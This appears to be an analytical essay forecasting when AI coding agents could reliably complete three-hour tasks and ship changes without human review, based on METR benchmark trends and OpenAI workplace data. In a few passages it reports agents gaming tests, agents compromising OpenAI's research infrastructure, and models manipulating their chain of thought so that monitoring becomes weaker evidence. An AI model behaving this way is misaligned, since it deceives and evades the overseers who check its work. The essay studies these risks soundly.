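The productivity forecasts were off by smaller ratios than the capability forecasts, but forecasts of use and productivity missed by more in calendar time. Developers in METR's first trial took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted with AI, and the experts' figures were off by a factor of about 1.9. The larger misses on time horizons were off by a factor of about 3.5, but that is only six or seven months of progress. By contrast, Amodei's forecast was more than a year early for Google, and METR's later productivity estimates still fell well short of what the experts had predicted for early 2025.

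The forecasts that missed were also mostly too early. Amodei and Zuckerberg run companies that build coding models, so they have a reason to promise a lot. That can't fully explain the errors, because METR's experts had a financial incentive to be accurate and still overestimated AI by more than the developers did.

Capability forecasts erred in both directions. METR's seven-month doubling time was too slow, but both of *AI 2027*'s forecasts for 2025 were too early, and so was Greenblatt's forecast of an eight-hour horizon. Among forecasts of use, Karpathy's was too late and Amodei's, about his own company, was roughly on time.

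Grouping the missed forecasts by how reliable the agents had to be shows a somewhat clearer pattern. Among forecasts of what agents could do half the time, some were too early and others too late. Forecasts that needed agents to be right most of the time were all too early, including *AI 2027*'s forecast of the 80% horizon, Zuckerberg's of an AI engineer and the experts' of time savings. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of lines of code required much less reliability, since a person could correct each line before it was merged. It came true first at the company whose staff knew the tool best.

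## Working out a date

If the odds of success inside OpenAI keep rising as they did in 2026, agents will finish 99% of three-hour tasks without help by about June 2029. METR's benchmark trend gives an earlier date, October 2027, and a more pessimistic reading of OpenAI's data gives October 2030. All three dates assume that a person still checks the finished work. A forecast for releasing changes that nobody has read needs further adjustments, some of which can't be calculated from published data.

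A three-hour task is in the middle of the two-to-four-hour group for which OpenAI published success rates, so both kinds of evidence apply to it. The 99% success rate is stricter than unassisted completion requires, since that standard allows up to one ticket in ten to need help. An agent with no checks behind it would need a success rate of roughly 99% to keep faulty changes to one in 100.

### From METR's 27 hours

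If the risk of failure per hour is constant, an agent that succeeds on 99% of three-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 3 / log₂(1/0.99), or 207 hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching 207 hours requires 7.7-fold growth, or 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 11 months, which gives a date of October 2027.

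That date is probably too early even for METR's own tasks. A constant hazard rate implies that a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours already succeeds on 93% of three-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve, with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% horizon, fits the measured ratios better and gives 87%. On that curve, the 50% horizon has to reach 622 hours, which takes 4.5 doublings and moves the date to March 2028.

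A task of 622 hours is about 16 weeks of work, far longer than any task METR has timed people on. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape up to that length. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody knows whether the curve has another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks.

### From OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. A straight line through those percentages rises 3.3 points a month and reaches 99% in February 2028. Nine days later it passes 100%, which is impossible for a success rate.

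Forecasters avoid this by extrapolating log-odds. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate. L is 0 when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so a straight-line trend in L never gives a success rate above 100%. Equal increases in L multiply the odds of success by the same factor.

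| | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 0.30 to 1 | −1.21 |
| October 2026 | 46% | 0.85 to 1 | −0.16 |
| Target | 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The log-odds rose by 1.05 in seven months, or 0.15 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4.76 would take another 32 months, until June 2029.

This is METR's logistic curve in another form. If the 50% horizon doubles at a steady rate and the curve keeps its slope, the log-odds at any fixed task length rise by the same amount every month. With a 3.6-month doubling time and the one-fifth ratio, METR's trend implies a rise of 0.17 a month, close to OpenAI's 0.15. So on this curve, agents are improving at nearly the same rate in the benchmark and the workplace data, but their current success rate on three-hour tasks is 87% in the benchmark and 46% in the workplace data.

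Assuming a constant hazard gives a later date from the same two success rates. It implies a 50% horizon of 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 hours in October, a doubling every 7.6 months. Reaching 207 hours takes 6.3 more doublings, or 48 months, which gives October 2030. The date is later because, near 99% success, the failure rate falls by a factor of 1.9 every seven months under constant hazard, compared with 2.9 under the log-odds line.

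June 2029 is preferable to October 2030 because the logistic curve fits METR's measured ratios better, but both dates are based on very little data.

### Two points make a weak trend

OpenAI's other group of tasks provides a simple test of this extrapolation. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to EconoTimes. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.18 a month, faster than for the shorter tasks. If both trends continued, the success rate on the longer tasks would overtake the rate on the shorter ones around December 2027 and reach 99% first, in about 28 months. It is hard to believe that agents would do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so at least one of the two trends must change.

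Small errors in the rates also change the estimate a great deal. The target would be 24 months away if the true rates were 20% in March and 49% in October, but 45 months away if they were 26% and 43%. An error of three points is quite possible when an AI system grades the work and leaves out uncertain cases.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. If better delegation accounts for half of the rise in log-odds, the agents themselves improved at half the apparent pace, and the date moves from mid-2029 to early 2032. The date could instead fall before mid-2029 if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

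Agents may also be succeeding more often partly because OpenAI spends more on each task. OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher was using a little over $600 of agent time a day by mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed the growth to several things, including a shift to more expensive models. If higher spending is part of the reason, the success rate depends on a budget that can't keep quadrupling every two months for long.

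Finally, a straight line in log-odds assumes that 100% is attainable. If 2% of a company's tickets are impossible, no agent will ever complete 99% of them. Excluding impossible tickets brings the date forward. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible in both months, the success rate on the rest would have risen from 29% to 57.5%, and the target would be 25 months away instead of 32.

### What each input does to the date

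The table changes one input at a time. The first row uses constant hazard, three-hour tasks and 99% success, with a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's data and 7.6 months for OpenAI's.

| Change | From METR's 27 hours | From OpenAI's success rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | October 2027 | October 2030 |
| Starting horizon 2.3 times longer | May 2027 | January 2030 |
| Starting horizon 2.3 times shorter | February 2028 | July 2031 |
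| Doubling every 3.6 months | October 2027 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every seven months | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| Logistic, 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Logistic, 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% one | March 2029 | June 2029 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | December 2028 | October 2030 |
| One-hour tasks | April 2027 | October 2029 |
| Eight-hour tasks | March 2028 | August 2031 |
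| 90% success | Already reached | August 2028 |
| 99.9% success | October 2028 | November 2032 |

The choice between benchmark and workplace data moves the date most, by three years in the first row. In METR's column, the shape of the curve matters most and can add nearly 18 months. In OpenAI's column, the doubling time and the required success rate matter most. Doubling every 3.6 months or accepting 90% success brings the date forward by just over two years, and requiring 99.9% delays it by about as long.

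The slope of the curve doesn't affect OpenAI's column because the success rates are for tasks of the same length as the target. A forecaster needs the slope, which shows how success falls as tasks get longer, only when converting from one length to another. A company's own record on three-hour tickets is therefore much more useful than a benchmark horizon for estimating when agents will finish them.

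ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human times could cause a shift of a factor of 2.3. The table applies this factor to both columns because OpenAI's task times are also estimates. It moves METR's date by only four months either way. An error in the starting point adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling. The two slow assumptions therefore compound. Seven-month doublings on the shallower logistic curve put METR's date in mid-2031, later than either assumption would alone.

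The slower doubling time may suit much of a company's work better. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly began rising faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

A company can also improve its own starting point. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes a July preprint on Leni, a system built around an existing model. In the preprint, Leni beat that model alone by 11 points on a spreadsheet benchmark and about 15 on GAIA. Neither benchmark involves company code, but if better tools and instructions raised a company's success rate on three-hour tickets from 46% to 61%, the gain would equal about four months of progress on the trend.

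Another way to estimate the date is to correct METR's trend for company work. The 50% horizon is five to 12 times shorter on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, and closing that gap takes 8 to 13 months at the recent doubling time. Adding this to the logistic date of March 2028 gives December 2028 to April 2029. These dates are encouragingly close to June 2029, but some agreement is expected because both estimates use the same October success rates and are independent only in their rates of improvement.

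Naam would make a larger correction. The ratio of 33 between benchmark and internal 80% horizons is about five doublings, or 18 months, which would move the logistic date to late 2029. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, in which case no fixed correction is enough.

The best single estimate for ordinary company tickets is the first half of 2029. A date before spring 2028 would require agents to do as well on company code as they do on METR's tasks, or to improve much faster than they did in 2026.

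### From finished tasks to unread changes

Automatic checks make the date earlier, because the agent no longer has to be right 99% of the time by itself. The table gives the month when the log-odds line from OpenAI's data reaches the success rate an agent would need to stay within each limit.

| Share of faults the checks catch | At most 1 faulty change in 100 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
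| None | June 2029 | September 2030 |
| 50% | January 2029 | May 2030 |
| 80% | July 2028 | October 2029 |

The calculation behind these dates counts every task that needed help as a faulty change. This overstates faults when an agent gets stuck and stops, because it produces nothing to release, and understates them when an agent appears to finish but its code contains an undiscovered fault. OpenAI does not publish how many failures are of each kind, so nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

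The time needed to gather evidence is easier to calculate. Showing that no more than one change in 1,000 is faulty takes about 3,000 changes without an escaped fault, followed by a wait for late faults to appear. With a 90-day wait, a company merging 1,300 agent-written changes a week needs about three and a half months. A team merging 70 a week, as OpenAI's experimental team did, needs about 13 months, so small teams will have to rely on other companies' records or accept weaker evidence. Few companies will drop review for all their code at once. The Claude Code team spent more than six months dropping it for the outer layers of one product.

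Some other allowances can't be computed at present. One is how often agents would game the tests on a company's own tickets, because Gray Swan's cheating rates come from artificial scenarios. Another is how long auditors, insurers and customers will take to accept changes without a named reviewer, because there is no trend to extend.

The third is how many errors human review currently catches. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that there is little data on how often reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They propose that AI companies look back at past work to see how well oversight performed, but rank this among the most laborious of their 14 measures. Without such figures, a company can't tell whether an agent checked by good tests is already safer than one checked by a human reviewer.

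Chan and colleagues also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They write about AI research, but the idea applies to any codebase. As agents make more changes, and more consequential ones, the acceptable fault rate may fall while companies are still trying to reach it.

### Six months without anyone stepping in

To maintain a system unattended, an agent must do well over a long run of tasks. If the work takes 500 three-hour tasks in six months, an agent with a 99% success rate would need help about five times and have a less than 1% chance of needing none. At 99.9%, that chance is about 61%. The log-odds line reaches 99.9% in September 2030, and showing that the system ran well for six months would take until March 2031.

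That date is closer to an earliest estimate than a central one, because the calculation assumes that somebody has already chosen the right 500 tasks and that no failure makes the next one more likely. But SWE-Maintain showed that agents do much worse when they start from their own broken code. Nobody has published success rates for noticing that a service is degrading, deciding which alert matters or recovering from a bad release under pressure, so allowances for these tasks can't be calculated either.

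If METR's trend continues, the 50% horizon would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of work, around June 2028. An agent would then have even odds of finishing one well-specified six-month project, which is weak evidence of whether it could keep a live system running.

Companies would also need a way to monitor unsupervised agents. The main method is to read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, but OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that this is becoming less useful, according to Fortune (2026). Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning, which makes it weaker evidence of what they intend.

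### If AI speeds up AI research

Progress may not follow a steady trend. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company's safety policy sets that threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra based her view on METR's public report on Anthropic and had not seen the redacted parts. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

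A pilot experiment supports part of this argument. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than developers' impressions. But the pilot tested only one task, with a score the agent could check as it worked. Agents are strongest on such tasks, and much of AI research is less clear-cut.

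METR's 3.6-month doubling time and OpenAI's March-to-October rise already include whatever help AI gave to AI research in 2026, so only further acceleration would bring the dates forward. The table shows the log-odds estimate of June 2029 recalculated with different rates of change.

| Pace of improvement after October 2026 | Date for 99% on three-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | April 2028 |
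| Stays the same | June 2029 |
| Falls by a quarter every year | October 2031 |
| Halves every year | Never; success levels off at about 92% |

A slowdown moves the date more than a speedup by the same factor. The date comes 14 months earlier if the pace keeps doubling, but agents never reach the target if the pace keeps halving.

### If compute runs short, or developers hold back

Computing power is the most likely reason for a slowdown. More researchers, human or artificial, help only if they have the machines to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

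(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and that AI's share falls below half if that compute is counted separately. For example, if labour and compute each rose 1.9-fold, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 1.4 times as fast.

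Tadepalli's argument is consistent with Anthropic having sped up, but it implies that the speed-up will be harder to sustain, because each further gain needs more machines as well as better agents. OpenAI also calls compute a limit on its progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

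Developers might also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

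A short pause like this hardly changes the forecast. If all improvement stopped for two weeks, the date would slip by two weeks, and in this case much of the work moved to other models. A one-year delay would take a much larger slowdown, such as halving the pace of improvement for two years. A rule that covered only the newest models might not slow progress that much.

### Other published dates, and what they are dates for

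OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that advances AI research under human supervision. This would be unassisted completion of harder work than ordinary tickets, with people still judging the results. On OpenAI's own trend, agents would still be well short of unsupervised work by then. The log-odds line projects that they will finish 92% of three-hour tasks without help, and constant hazard gives 85%. An AI researcher that needed help with one in ten of these short tasks could still be very valuable to OpenAI, as its less reliable agents were in 2026.

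Leaders of other companies have given similar dates for similar goals. Chan and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". None of these goals includes an error rate, so a company could announce success while its staff still read every change.

Mowshowitz's date is for a more radical event, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little need for people. Extrapolating naively, Mowshowitz thinks this may be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that developers could stop. This date, Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence and the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates for a superhuman AI researcher all conflict with a steady trend in workplace success rates. For agents to reach 99% on three-hour tasks by November 2027, their log-odds of success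 would have to rise about 2.4 times as fast as they did at OpenAI in 2026. Agents could transform AI research without reaching that standard on every ticket, but full self-improvement would be hard to sustain if they still needed people to step in on ordinary engineering work.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Their argument is about society as a whole and gives no date for software, but of the three events, it is most relevant to unreviewed changes. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor also told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

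If they are right, the 2029 estimate is for when a company could start considering dropping review for ordinary three-hour tickets. Companies whose contracts require a second person's approval would drop it later, however good the agents were. Other companies with good tests and easily reversed changes could drop it sooner, as a few already have.
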